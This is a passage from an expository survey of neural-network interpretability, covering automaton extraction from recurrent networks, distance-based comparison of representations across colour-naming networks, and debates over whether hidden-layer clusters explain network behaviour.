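One of Kolen's simpler examples is a rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops any whole part, so that 0.62 becomes 0.24. Let the output be A if the number is below 0.5 and B otherwise. Starting from 0.30, the numbers are 0.30, 0.60, 0.20, 0.40, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.20. Starting from 0.31, they are 0.31, 0.62, 0.24, 0.48, 0.96, 0.92 and 0.84. The first six outputs are the same, A B A A B B, but the seventh is A for the first sequence and B for the second. The gap between the two sequences doubles at every step, from 0.01 to 0.64.

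Applying the extraction procedure to the sequence that starts at 0.31 gives a different machine for each cell size:

| Cells | States found | First wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4th |
| 4 | 3 | 6th |
| 8 | 5 | 9th |
| 16 | 10 | 15th |

Minimisation does not reduce any of these machines. Finer cells postpone the error but add states, so the number of states reflects the observer's choice of cells. Very fine cells would capture this sequence, because it starts to repeat after 22 numbers. For most starting numbers the sequence never repeats, and no finite machine is correct.

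The procedure does not reveal this, because it follows only the first vector to enter each cell. With two cells, some numbers below 0.5 lead to another number below 0.5 and others do not, but the procedure records only one of these two transitions. Schellhammer and colleagues recorded all the transitions, so they saw such conflicts and resolved them by majority.

Kolen also argued that how an observer divides up a system's states can change the kind of machine it seems to be. In his example, an observer watches a dot on a spinning wheel and notes at regular intervals whether it is on the left or the right. The record consists of runs of "right" followed by runs of "left" of nearly the same length. Describing such records for wheels of every speed requires matching one count against another, which no finite automaton can do for unlimited counts. If the observer divides the circle into three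 regions, the description requires a still more powerful type of grammar, although the wheels are the same. This argument is less convincing than the one about diverging points, because the complexity comes from pooling wheels of all speeds. With two regions, a single wheel produces at most three kinds of run pairs, and a finite automaton can list those.

Kolen accepted that none of this matters to an engineer who wants only the automaton and discards the network. Researchers still use networks this way, for example in *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026), which concerns automata that turn one string into another.

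### When the machine is exact

Extraction is sound if all vectors in a region give the same output and each symbol sends them all into a single region. The machine then agrees with the network on every string, however long, because the network's exact position within a region makes no difference. The one-unit network for odd and even counts would meet both conditions if a 1 sent all activity below 0.2 to above 0.8 and all activity above 0.8 to below 0.2, while a 0 kept activity in the same range. The doubling rule fails the second condition for any division into small intervals, because it doubles each interval's width.

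Drift is harmless in a network that meets these conditions, and a network can meet them by pulling nearby vectors together. If each step halves the distance between vectors in the same region, and rounding or noise adds at most 0.01 per step, the total deviation never exceeds 0.01 + 0.005 + 0.0025 + ... = 0.02.

Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation*, showed that any network that carries out a finite-state computation reliably under small disturbances must keep the vectors for different states in separate regions. Casey also argued that networks with noisy hidden units can perform only finite-state computations, and later repaired a flaw in that argument in *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages*. Maass and Orponen (1996), in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, similarly found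 that even a tiny amount of noise reduces the computing power of a broad class of systems to that of a finite automaton.

These results only partly address Kolen's criticism. They imply that a reliable network has suitable regions, but not that equal intervals or k-means will find them, or that there are few enough of them to understand. Many trained networks are also not reliable in this sense. Whenever an extracted machine is perfect but its network makes mistakes, at least one of the two conditions does not hold.

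### Correcting the partition

In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) used Dana Angluin's L\* algorithm instead of fixing the cells in advance. L\* learns an automaton through two kinds of query: whether a given string is accepted, and whether a proposed automaton is correct. The first can be answered directly by running the network on the string.

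To answer the second, the method builds another automaton from cells in activation space, starting with a single cell, and compares it with the one L\* proposes. If the two disagree on a string, the method checks how the network classifies it. If L\*'s automaton is wrong, L\* receives the string as a counterexample and revises its proposal. If the cell-based automaton is wrong, the method splits the cell that grouped two different kinds of vector together. The first split is deliberately large, but each later one adds only one cell. Every split is therefore justified by the network's behaviour, and Kolen had argued that fixed partitions lack this justification.

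Weiss and colleagues measured the accuracy of the extracted machines against the network, not the grammar. They trained nine networks with 50 to 500 hidden units per layer on random 10-state automata. Eight of the extracted machines had 10 or 11 states, and the other had 155. Average agreement with the networks was at least 99.8%, even on strings of 1,000 symbols. Dividing each unit's range in two, as in the older procedure, produced machines that often had more than 60,000 states and were still incomplete after 1,000 seconds.

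The method also found errors that ordinary testing had missed. One network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. Within seconds, the method found that the network accepted "25.net" and "5x.nem", which have no "@". No small automaton described this network. After about three minutes, L\* produced an automaton with 134 states, which did little better than chance on the training strings.

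Balanced brackets set a different kind of limit, because no finite automaton can match brackets nested to arbitrary depth. For a network trained on them, each new counterexample let L\* handle one more level of nesting, up to a depth of eight. The search then found an unbalanced string that the network wrongly accepted. Automata extracted using k-means with up to 100 clusters only roughly handled a depth of three. *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (2026) uses tree automata, which can represent nested structure.

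Weiss and colleagues' machine describes the network's behaviour better than those of Giles and colleagues, but it describes the hidden layer less directly. L\* builds it from the network's answers, and the cells serve only to find counterexamples, so its states need not correspond to clusters. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms, the experiments support the machine's behavioural faithfulness but do not establish its explanatory faithfulness. Agreement between the two automata does not prove that either matches the network on every string.

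### States that merge during training

Later methods can extract automata from a wider range of networks. *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (Merrill and Tsilivis, 2022) starts with many states and merges them. This produced faithful automata for all seven Tomita languages, a standard set of small test problems. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) extended extraction to networks whose inputs are numerical vectors instead of symbols from a short list.

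van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, asked why a network should form a finite automaton at all. They trained a recurrent network with 100 hidden units to tell whether a string contained an odd or even number of 1s, using all strings of up to 10 symbols. It then gave correct answers for strings of up to 10,000 symbols. At each stage of training they extracted an automaton, treating two strings as the same state if they produced the same hidden vector.

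At first the automaton grew into a complete tree with a separate state for every training string, which amounts to memorising the strings. Once the training error reached zero, states began to merge. When enough had merged for the automaton to become finite, the network's error dropped for all string lengths at the same time. Giles and colleagues had seen a similar rise and fall in the number of states in a network with four hidden units.

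van Rossem and Saxe trace the merging to the fact that nearby hidden vectors give similar outputs. If two strings require the same answer and one already gets it, moving the other's vector closer reduces the error. Their mathematical model predicts that two states can merge only if the training data requires the same outputs from them after every continuation. All 103,460 pairs that merged in the experiment met this condition. This is close to the definition of a state that Kolen accused extraction of ignoring, except that it covers only continuations in the training data. And once vectors coincide, the number of states no longer depends on the observer's choice of cells.

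The final automaton had many more than two states because not all equivalent states had merged, but minimisation reduced it to the two-state machine. Merging also required enough training data and small starting weights. Without them, the network learned the training strings but performed at chance on strings of 100 symbols.

The result carries over less well to transformers, which have no single step that turns one hidden vector into the next. Van Rossem and Saxe trained a small transformer on subtraction with numbers that wrap around, as on a clock, and found no clear merging in its hidden layer. Its attention matrix, which sets how strongly each input position draws on the others, did show a similar pattern of splitting and merging, but they could not say how this would produce an algorithm.

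## Colour-naming networks: do different networks form the same clusters?

A cluster or an extracted state is specific to one network. A second network trained on the same task has different weights and may have a different number of hidden units, so the two networks' activation vectors cannot be compared number by number. For NETtalk, Sejnowski and Rosenberg instead compared the cluster trees of three networks by eye. A numerical method of comparison later came out of a philosophical dispute about whether positions in activation space can be concepts.

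### Churchland's proposal and the objection to it

In 1989, the philosopher Paul Churchland argued that activation space captures similarity of meaning, so that the closer two activation vectors lie, the more similar the things they represent. This view, called state-space semantics, fits findings that people largely agree on which things are similar, recognise a word faster just after a related one, and find some members of a category more typical than others.

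The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in their 1992 book *Holism* that the proposal gives no way to tell when two people share a concept. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If concepts are positions, two people have similar concepts only if these lie in similar positions in the same space.
2. Two spaces are the same only if they have the same dimensions.
3. The dimensions of an activation space are its units, and these differ between networks in number and in what drives them.
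4. Units in different networks might still stand for the same properties, but to establish this, one would already have to know when two things have the same meaning.
5. The proposal therefore depends on the notion of sameness of meaning that it was supposed to make unnecessary.

They thought that communication and scientific progress would be impossible if the meaning of each thought depended on its relations to all the thinker's other thoughts and nobody could compare these relations between people.

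Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, rejected step 2. They agreed that what a pattern represents depends on its relations to other patterns. But these relations are distances, and an observer can compare distances without matching any dimensions.

### Correlating distances

The method requires the same inputs for both networks. With *m* inputs, each network has *m* activation vectors and *m*(*m* − 1)/2 distances between pairs of them. If *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance between inputs *i* and *j* in one network and *e*ᵢⱼ is the distance between them in the other, the similarity of the networks is the correlation

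*r* = Σ(*d*ᵢⱼ − *d̄*)(*e*ᵢⱼ − *ē*) / √[Σ(*d*ᵢⱼ − *d̄*)² × Σ(*e*ᵢⱼ − *ē*)²]

where *d̄* and *ē* are the average distances and each sum covers all the pairs. Take three colour samples and two networks of different sizes:

| Sample | Network A (2 hidden units) | Network B (3 hidden units) |
|---|---|---|
| Red | (0.1, 0.1) | (0.8, 0.2, 0.1) |
| Purple | (0.1, 0.4) | (0.8, 0.4, 0.1) |
| Green | (0.5, 0.1) | (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) |

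In network A, the distances are 0.30 between red and purple, 0.40 between red and green, and 0.50 between purple and green. In network B, they are 0.20, 0.50 and 0.54. The correlation between the two sets of distances is 0.91, although no unit in one network corresponds to a unit in the other. Shifting, rotating or reflecting all the points of a network does not change the distances, and enlarging the whole space changes them but not the correlation.

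Laakso and Cottrell considered comparing cluster trees instead, but knew of no accepted way to put a number on the agreement between two trees. (Statisticians had in fact published such measures since the 1960s.)

### The experiment

Laakso and Cottrell trained networks to name the colours of 627 samples. Each network had five output units, for red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The data were readings of the light from each sample at different wavelengths, which the researchers converted into four input codes. They compared these to the sense organs of four species:

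| Code | Input units | Description of a sample |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 12 | Readings at 12 wavelengths, each scaled to between 0 and 1 |
| Binary | 96 | The same readings, each written as eight 0s and 1s |
| Gaussian | 60 | The same readings, each as a bump of activity over five units |
| Sequential | 3 | The sample's number in the list, from 001 to 627, with one unit per digit |

For each code, they trained five networks with three hidden units from different random weights, then correlated the distances:

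| Comparison | Input codes | Hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Same code, different starting weights | – | Above 0.87 |
| Real and Gaussian | Nearly 1 | Above 0.8 |
| Binary and either of these | About 0.6 | Above 0.8 |
| Sequential and any other | Close to 0 | Somewhat lower |

In the three codes based on light, cluster trees of the inputs mixed greens with other colours. Trees of the hidden activity grouped the samples by colour.

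A second experiment varied the number of hidden units from 1 to 10, using the sequential code and a version of the real code with all 61 original readings. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn. Among the rest, networks of different sizes that shared a code had an average correlation of 0.934, for both codes. Ten networks with five hidden units, trained from different starting weights, were correlated about as strongly.

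This agreement did not come from the inputs alone. Distances in the hidden layer correlated with distances in the input at only 0.23 for the real code and 0.33 for the sequential one. If two hidden layers each correlated with the input at 0.23 and had nothing else in common, they would correlate with each other at about 0.05 (0.23²).

The colour names are a more likely source. All the networks learned the same five names, so they all had to separate the same five groups of samples. With groups of roughly equal size, about a fifth of all pairs of samples share a colour. Suppose that in two networks, samples of different colours lie on average 1 unit further apart than samples of the same colour, and that the distances vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 0.2. If this variation is unrelated between the networks, the difference between the two averages contributes 0.2 × 0.8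 = 0.16 to the variance of the distances and the variation around them contributes 0.04, so the correlation is 0.16/0.20 = 0.80. Two networks can therefore show a correlation this high even if they agree only on which samples belong together, and not on whether, for example, red lies nearer to purple than to green.

Shared names do not guarantee a high correlation either. In the second experiment, networks trained on the real code correlated with those trained on the sequential code at only about 0.3, which Laakso and Cottrell attributed to shorter training. They concluded that individuals with different sense organs may represent the world in similar ways, but their evidence is much stronger for networks that share an input code.

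Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, describes the longer version of the study, which Laakso and Cottrell published in *Philosophical Psychology* in 2000. This version compared the rank order of the distances instead of their sizes, and all the networks with at least three hidden units scored high. In the three-sample example, the ranks agree perfectly. Shea also cites work by Dawson and colleagues in which networks trained on the same task arrived at quite different arrangements.

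### Is similar geometry the same as similar meaning?

Churchland said in 1998 that Laakso and Cottrell had answered the challenge. He also revised his view, holding that a point's content depends on its position relative to the other meaningful points and on its causal relations to stable features of the environment.

Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, replied that similarity of meaning could not replace sameness of meaning even if similarity were measurable. A comatose Nixon on his deathbed would be similar to a dead Nixon, but "Nixon is dead" would still be false. The same problem arises in explaining behaviour, since someone who wants a diamond may not want a good imitation. Things can be similar in some respects and not in others, and it can matter which, whereas identical things are the same in every respect.

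This point applies to the correlation of distances, which combines all the respects in which the inputs differ into one number. Two networks could have a correlation of 0.9 and still differ in the respect that determines some of their answers.

Their other objection was that Churchland had confused two kinds of space. In his example of a space for faces, the dimensions are properties such as nose width, whereas in a neural space each dimension is the activity of one neuron. Showing that two brains have similar neural spaces does not show that they have similar concepts, unless a separate argument connects neural similarity to conceptual similarity.

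Fodor and Lepore gave the example of two people who agree on how hard, dark and heavy rocks are, but one of them also thinks that rocks are more alive than turtles. Their concepts of a rock match on every dimension they share, yet few people would call them the same concept.

Some of this criticism misdescribes the method. Fodor and Lepore took Churchland to be fitting the smaller network's space inside the larger one's, but correlating distances does not require the networks to share any dimensions. Shea, who holds that clusters are what carry a network's content, adds that networks with different numbers of hidden units can sort the inputs into the same clusters, so an extra unit need not add a dimension of meaning. The rocks example is harder to dismiss, because the correlation covers only the inputs tested, and two networks that agree on 627 colour samples may still treat other inputs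 quite differently.

Distances also cannot determine which cluster stands for which colour. If five clusters were all equally far apart, all 120 ways of assigning the five colours to them would give the same distances. Laakso and Cottrell avoided this ambiguity by labelling each point with the sample that produced it. That information comes from outside the network's geometry, as in Churchland's second condition. Fodor and Lepore asked why, if causal relations to red things can give one representation its meaning, causal relations to dogs should not do the same for the concept of a dog, without positions in a space.

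This is a serious problem for a theory of meaning. It is less serious for an analyst trying to understand a network, because the analyst already knows what the inputs are and wants to find out whether two networks arrange them similarly.

Francisco Calvo Garzón raised a further difficulty in 2003, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a deep one for any theory of this type. Two people know very different things about their grandmothers, so their activation patterns for "grandmother" would relate very differently to their other patterns and would score low on a measure of similarity. This problem did not arise for Laakso and Cottrell's networks because they all learned from the same samples.

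### From distances to similarity scores

Neuroscientists applied the same idea on a larger scale. In 2008, Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced representational similarity analysis, citing Laakso and Cottrell's study as related earlier work. A researcher presents the same stimuli to a brain and a model, makes a table for each showing how much its responses to every pair of stimuli differ, and compares the two tables. Because the rows and columns of each table are stimuli, the same method can compare a person with a monkey, or a brain scan with a layer of hidden units.

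Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Simon Kornblith and colleagues proposed for comparing network layers in 2019, uses products instead of distances. It first subtracts each unit's average activity. Then, for every pair of inputs, it multiplies the two activation vectors unit by unit and adds up the results. The total, *k*ᵢⱼ, is high if both inputs move the layer away from its average in the same direction. With *l*ᵢⱼ for the same quantity in the other network, the linear version is

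CKA = Σ*k*ᵢⱼ*l*ᵢⱼ / √(Σ*k*ᵢⱼ² × Σ*l*ᵢⱼ²)

where the sums also pair each input with itself. The score runs from 0 to 1, and for the three colour samples it is 0.96. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* describes linear CKA as the de facto standard in machine learning, in a field "hopelessly replete with competing methods".

CKA gives most weight to the features that vary most. Suppose two networks share one feature, and each also has one of its own with a tenth of the variance. If the three features are unrelated, the CKA score is 100/101, or 0.99, because the formula squares the variances. The simple and complicated features in Lampinen and colleagues' network differed in variance by about this much, so a comparison with a second network that shared only the simple feature could give an almost perfect score. Comparing clusters would probably miss the difference too.

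### Similar distances, different clusters

A high score does not guarantee that two networks form the same groups. Shea notes that the test does not measure clustering directly, and that two networks could arrange their inputs alike without forming clusters at all. They can also form different ones. Suppose the vectors for six inputs lie along a line in both networks:

| Network | Positions of inputs 1 to 6 | Groups on either side of the widest gap |
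|---|---|---|
| C | 0, 1, 2, 3.5, 4.5, 5.5 | 1–3 and 4–6 |
| D | 0, 1, 2.5, 3.5, 4.5, 5.5 | 1–2 and 3–6 |

Input 3 changes groups even though the distances correlate at 0.98. The correlation depends mostly on the long distances, which hardly differ, while the grouping depends on which of two short distances is slightly longer.

Two networks can also form the same clusters but get a low score. Suppose each network forms three very tight clusters of two samples. In one network, the red cluster lies at 0, the purple one at 1 and the green one at 10. In the other, purple and green are swapped. The clusters have the same members, and both networks could name every sample correctly, but the distances between samples correlate at −0.08. Shea concludes that, for networks that form clusters, a high score is good evidence of matching clusters, but a low score is not evidence against them.

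Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024), in *The topology and geometry of neural representations*, propose an extension of representational similarity analysis that puts less weight on exact distances, so as to ignore noise and individual quirks that don't affect the computation. A simple version counts all distances below one threshold as 0 and all above another as 1. With thresholds of 0.2 and 0.8, the correlation for the two networks with identical clusters rises from −0.08 to 1. With thresholds of 1 and 1.5, the correlation between networks C and D falls from 0.98 to 0.66. The score then reflects the clusters more closely, but the analyst has to choose the thresholds, much as they have to choose the number of clusters in k-means.

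Townsend (2023) extended Laakso and Cottrell's method to small face-recognition networks and found that the relations between categories of faces can differ from one network to another. Some of these relations may be artificial rather than reflecting intuitive concepts. If so, a finding that one cluster lies next to another may apply only to the network studied.

### Similar scores, different mechanisms

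Networks with similar distances and clusters may still reach their answers in different ways. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) treats whether similar representations lead to similar behaviour as an open question. Grujičić argues in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition* that representational similarity analysis cannot establish that an image network recognises objects by the same mechanism as the brain. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues attribute contradictory findings about brains and image networks to mistakenly inferring similar mechanisms from similar representations.

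Laakso and Cottrell's sequential code shows how such a mistake could arise. Their list of samples was sorted by colour, with 115 reds, then 120 yellows and so on, so a sample's number was a good guide to its colour. A network with this code received no information about light but could learn, for example, that low numbers are red, while a network with the real code had to learn which wavelengths are strong in red samples. In the first experiment, the hidden layers of both kinds of network arranged the samples in fairly similar ways. Shuffling the list before numbering the samples would have removed the link between number and colour, and only the networks that used light could still have named a new sample's colour.

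## Whether clusters explain what a network does

Networks with similar clusters can reach their answers in different ways, and philosophers and psychologists disagree about what clusters explain. Some treat an interpreted set of clusters as the start of a theory of the task. Others hold that clusters are the network's own representations and help explain its success on new inputs. The argument for the second view depends on an assumption about how the hidden layer affects the output, and a network with two hidden units is enough to test that assumption.

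### A theory that comes after the network

The philosopher Andy Clark argued in the early 1990s that a fully interpreted cluster analysis is the nearest thing neural network research has to a competence theory. *Connectionism, competence, and explanation* (Clark, 1990) describes such a theory as an account of the abstract structure of a solution to a problem, which specifies more than the correct answers but leaves open the exact steps for reaching them. For addition, a competence theory would include the rules that digits stand for units, tens and hundreds, and that ten of each make one of the next. It would not specify where a person or machine stores the carried digit, so many procedures fit the same theory.

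In classical cognitive science, the competence theory comes first. A linguist writes a grammar, and researchers then expect the mind, or a program that models it, to work by using that grammar. With neural networks, researchers first train a network that works, then analyse it to develop a theory of how it works. Clark also discusses Paul Smolensky's "Newtonian" view of classical theories, which holds that a grammar can describe part of a network's behaviour in idealised form even though the network does not work by using knowledge of the grammar.

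NETtalk's cluster tree is far from a complete competence theory. It gives categories, such as vowels and consonants, but not the rules for how neighbouring letters determine whether "c" is pronounced as in "cat" or as in "icy". Unlike the theory of addition, which is enough to let a person add, the tree is not enough to let a person read a word aloud. Thornton's complaint that clusters mainly reflect the training text is a weaker objection here, because a competence theory is supposed to describe the structure of the task.

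Michael McCloskey's *Networks and Theories* (1991) argues that networks are neither theories of human cognition nor simulations of theories, although they may help researchers develop theories. If a network makes the same reading errors as people, a psychologist has to explain how both of them read. The match may depend on details that nobody intended as claims about the mind, such as the learning procedure or the number of hidden units. Until researchers know what produces the network's performance, they cannot tell which theory of reading it supports.

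Christopher Green raised a related objection in *Are Connectionist Models Theories of Cognition?* Conventional theories in psychology can contain dozens of entities, but each represents something in particular and has its own supporting evidence. A typical network has dozens or hundreds of units and up to thousands of connections, and few are known to represent anything in particular.

Goldsmith (1998) replied that the theoretical terms are those of a more abstract description of what the network does, not the units or connections. Mark Seidenberg's *Connectionist Models and Cognitive Theory* (1993) placed the theory at an even more general level, as a small set of principles that apply in many domains. Both replies are compatible with McCloskey's objection, because it concerns networks that nobody has interpreted. But Goldsmith's reply requires an abstract description that is also true of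 how the network works, and Shea proposed that clusters provide one.

### Clusters instead of units

Shea starts from a sceptic who accepts that networks can perform tasks but thinks there is nothing to explain beyond their having fitted the training examples. The weights do determine every response. But two networks trained on the same task usually have very different weights, so a list of weights does not show why both succeed. Shea therefore sets four requirements for a vocabulary that describes a network's internal states:

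1. It leaves out particular weights and patterns of activity.
2. It describes something in the network that could be the mechanism by which it performs the task.
3. It applies to other networks trained on the same task.
4. It helps explain why the network is also right about inputs outside its training set.

According to Shea, the usual vocabulary does not meet these requirements. In that vocabulary, each hidden unit stands for a "microfeature", a property shared by the inputs that activate the unit, and a whole pattern is a mixture of microfeatures. These properties are often long lists of alternatives, and they are rarely the same in two networks. Adding or removing a unit changes the meaning of every pattern in the layer. Shea thinks Fodor and Lepore assumed this reading when they denied that networks of different sizes could share concepts.

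Shea also objects that microfeatures are too easy to find. Even in an untrained network, some inputs activate a given unit more than others, so an analyst can always list what those inputs share. Shea takes this as a reductio, since nobody has reason to think that random weights represent anything.

Single units sometimes do better than this, as the bands for the three connectives in the logic network show. Clusters can also form without training, as they did in Kolen's network with random weights. Shea, in *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content*, writes that NETtalk had no relevant clusters before training, but Sejnowski and Rosenberg did not report checking this. Shea's theory partly avoids the problem, because it counts only the activation vectors of training inputs that the finished network classifies correctly, and an untrained network classifies few inputs correctly.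 But if training changed only the output weights, clusters that were there from the start would become representations even though their activation vectors had stayed the same.

Shea proposes that clusters of activation vectors, rather than microfeatures, carry meaning in a hidden layer. A modest version of the proposal treats the vector at the centre of each cluster as a basic item and every other vector as a combination of these items. A radical version ignores differences within a cluster, as a computer chip might treat every voltage from 0 to 1.4 volts as a 0 and every higher voltage as a 1.

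Shea concedes that the comparison with voltages is inexact. If a vector's position within its cluster affects the output, as with "pint" and "tint" in Bullinaria's reading network, the analyst also needs to divide the cluster more finely.

In *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems*, Shea (2007) again considered which things in a network carry content and argued, as before, that networks have representations. In *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, Shea (2021) applied the approach to deep networks, where the representations are patterns of activity across each layer rather than the activity of single units.

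### What a cluster represents

On Shea's account, a cluster represents a property that its training inputs share and that sets them apart from the inputs in other clusters. The property must also be relevant, causally or by definition, to what the outputs represent. In NETtalk, one such property is being a vowel. This example works best with Rosenberg's version of the network, because the output code of the 1987 version already distinguished vowels from consonants.

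Shea rules out artificial properties such as "red or blue or green or yellow" on the grounds that they play no part in causal laws. This restriction partly explains why clusters seem to have simpler meanings than units. Applying it to single units would also remove their long lists of alternatives, leaving many units with no meaning.

Shea holds that clusters help explain a network's success on new inputs if four conditions are met:

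1. The network correctly classifies some inputs whose codes differ from those in the training set.
2. These inputs fall into the same hidden-layer clusters as training inputs.
3. They do so because they share a property with those training inputs.
4. The property is relevant to the task.

Suppose Rosenberg's network receives an unfamiliar word, and the activation vector for one of its vowels falls among the vectors for vowels from training. The network then processes the new vowel much as it processed the old ones, and this works because the new input is also a vowel. Shea argues that the explanation has to mention this shared property of being a vowel, because the new input pattern differs from every earlier one.

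A cluster can also misrepresent an input. If the vector for a consonant falls in the vowel cluster, the hidden layer represents that consonant as a vowel. This usually makes the output wrong, although a second error could correct it. Even when the hidden layer correctly places a sound among the vowels, the output may be the wrong vowel.

Shea's account answers several questions that Stich (1994) raised in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, a review of Clark's book *Associative Engines*. Stich complained that Clark did not make clear which parts of a network represent anything, when in training they begin to, or how they could misrepresent. Shea answers that clusters represent, that they begin to once training has formed them, and that they misrepresent inputs that lack the relevant property. Stich also mentions William Ramsey's more radical criticism that talk of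 representation explains nothing in this research.

An example in van Gelder's *Connectionism and Dynamical Explanation* (1991) gives Ramsey some support. A network by Rumelhart and McClelland produced the past tense of English verbs and got the irregular verb "bid" right without having been trained on it. Van Gelder explains this by the similarity between the input pattern for "bid" and those for other irregular verbs, and by how the network maps regions of input space to outputs. His explanation does not use hidden clusters or their meanings.

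Shea infers too quickly that a new input is unlike anything before it. An input pattern can be new and still closely resemble the training patterns, as a new word does when it shares most of its letters with familiar ones. The appeal to meaning is stronger when the input codes have no such similarity, as in Elman's word-prediction network.

### Does similar treatment require closeness?

There are many ways to group activation vectors, so Shea has to explain why closeness should matter most. Shea argues that because the next layer receives the hidden activity through fixed weights, vectors that are close together produce similar results, whatever the weights are. Shea adds that closeness is "the only way of ensuring similar treatment in the next stage of processing".

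Whether two vectors of hidden activations are close enough to have similar effects on the output depends on the network's weights. The total input to an output unit can differ between them by at most the distance between the vectors times the length of the unit's weight vector. With a single weight, a distance of 0.2 changes the total input by 2 if the weight is 10 and by 20 if it is 100, and a change of 20 is enough to take a logistic unit from nearly 0 to nearly 1.

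Closeness is also not the only way for two vectors to get the same treatment. Take a network with two hidden units and one logistic output unit. The outgoing weight is 0 for unit 1 and 10 for unit 2, and the output unit has a bias of −5, a fixed amount added to its total input. Four inputs give these results:

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Total input to output unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
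| A | 0.1 | 0.4 | −1 | 0.27 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.73 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.4 | −1 | 0.27 |
| D | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.73 |

A and B are 0.2 apart, as are C and D, while A and C are 0.8 apart. Hierarchical clustering and k-means with two groups therefore both put A with B and C with D. Yet A and C have the same output, even though they are in different clusters. If an output above 0.5 means "yes", each cluster contains one "yes" and one "no", so knowing an input's cluster does not help predict the answer. The centres of the two clusters, (0.1, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.5), both give an output of 0.5, which favours neither answer.

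Training seldom leaves a weight at exactly 0, but a weight close to 0 would have nearly the same effect. Bullinaria's reading network had a milder version of the problem, because some of its hidden units affected the output much less than others.

Shea could reply that these clusters represent nothing unless they meet the four conditions. If unit 1 responds to something irrelevant to the task, the clusters fail the fourth condition. But a property can be relevant to the task without the network using it. Suppose inputs A, B, C and D are a cat, a bat, a penguin and a sparrow, and the output indicates whether the animal can fly. Unit 1's activation is high for birds, and unit 2's is slightly higher for animals that fly, so the clusters are mammals and birds.

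The network receives a robin for the first time, and its activation vector is (0.9, 0.6). The network correctly outputs that a robin flies. The vector falls in the bird cluster, it does so because a robin is a bird, and being a bird is relevant to flying. All four conditions are met, so on Shea's account the cluster represents birds and helps explain the correct output. But the outgoing weight from the unit that separates birds from mammals is 0, so the distinction has no effect on the output.

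Shea partly anticipates this problem with an optional refinement called processing topography analysis. The analyst works out how much a small change at each point in activation space would affect the next layer, and marks the places where the effect is large. Such a place can split a cluster, and clusters with none between them can merge. In the example, the output changes fastest where unit 2 is at 0.5. This boundary separates A from B and C from D, so A merges with C, B merges with D, and the new clusters match the answers.

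The refinement makes the clusters more relevant to the output but less informative about the processing that leads to it. In the last hidden layer, the clusters nearly repeat the outputs, so grouping the cat with the penguin because the network answers "no" to both adds little to the list of answers. Shea would also let the analyst consider possible meanings when drawing the final boundaries, so that the clusters get simple meanings. Finding simple meanings is then weaker evidence that the network itself uses those categories.

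### Taking the outgoing weights into account

Contribution analysis, which Bullinaria applied to damaged networks, is another way to take the outgoing weights into account. Sanger introduced it in 1989. In Sanger's version, as Shultz and Elman describe it, the sign of the correct output is a third factor:

contribution = activity of the sending unit × its weight to an output unit × sign of the correct output

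The sign is positive if the output unit should be on and negative if it should be off, so a positive contribution pushes the output towards the correct answer and a negative one pushes it away. Sanger calculated the contributions for a small version of NETtalk and ran principal component analysis on them separately for each output unit and each hidden unit. The analyses for output units showed how the hidden units jointly produced each output, and those for hidden units showed which outputs each unit contributed to.

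Leaving out the sign, the contributions in the two-unit example are (0, 4) for A and C and (0, 6) for B and D. Clustering these instead of the activity levels gives groups that match the network's answers.

Shultz and Elman extended the method to networks that add hidden units one at a time during training. In these networks, every input and hidden unit also has a direct connection to the output, so the hidden activity gives only part of the picture. They trained three networks on each task and ran principal component analysis on all the contributions together:

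| Task | What the components separated |
|---|---|
| Is exactly one of two numbers above 0.5? | Four groups of inputs, for the four combinations of high and low |
| Is the sum of two numbers greater than, less than or equal to a third? | The three answers |
| The same for the product | The three answers, and smaller groups related to the numbers multiplied |
| Sum or product, as a fourth input indicates | The answers, and adding from multiplying |
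| Which of two interlocking spirals does a point lie on? | Sectors of the spirals |

Networks trained on the same task differed in their components and often in their number of hidden units, but they made the same main distinctions. In this respect, the method meets Shea's requirement that a description apply to other networks trained on the same task.

However, Shultz and Elman's analysis of the contributions removed most of the information about the weights. They applied principal component analysis to the correlations among contributions, and multiplying all of a unit's activity levels by the same weight does not change the strength of its correlations. In the two-unit example, a weight of 0.01 for unit 1 would give contributions of 0.001 and 0.009. These hardly affect the output, but in a correlation they count as much as unit 2's contributions of 4 and 6. Analysing the unstandardised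 contributions would avoid this.

The sign of the correct output is also a problem, because it adds information that the network does not have when it produces its answer. In the addition networks, one component separated "greater" from "less", with "equal" in between, and another separated "equal" from the other two. The correct outputs alone would produce this layout, because the two output units should be on and off for "greater", off and on for "less", and both on for "equal". Even a unit with the same activity for every input would therefore have contributions that form three groups in this arrangement.

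In the spirals task, multiplying the contributions by a sign may have hidden a difference between points. Each point has a counterpart on the other spiral, directly opposite it across the centre, and the components treated the two alike. If the original contributions of the two points were equal in size but opposite in sign, multiplying them by opposite signs would make them identical. Shultz and Elman acknowledged that the scaling seemed to obscure part of the solution. They suggested that leaving it out might be useful, although the analysis would then no longer show which contributions help and which hinder.

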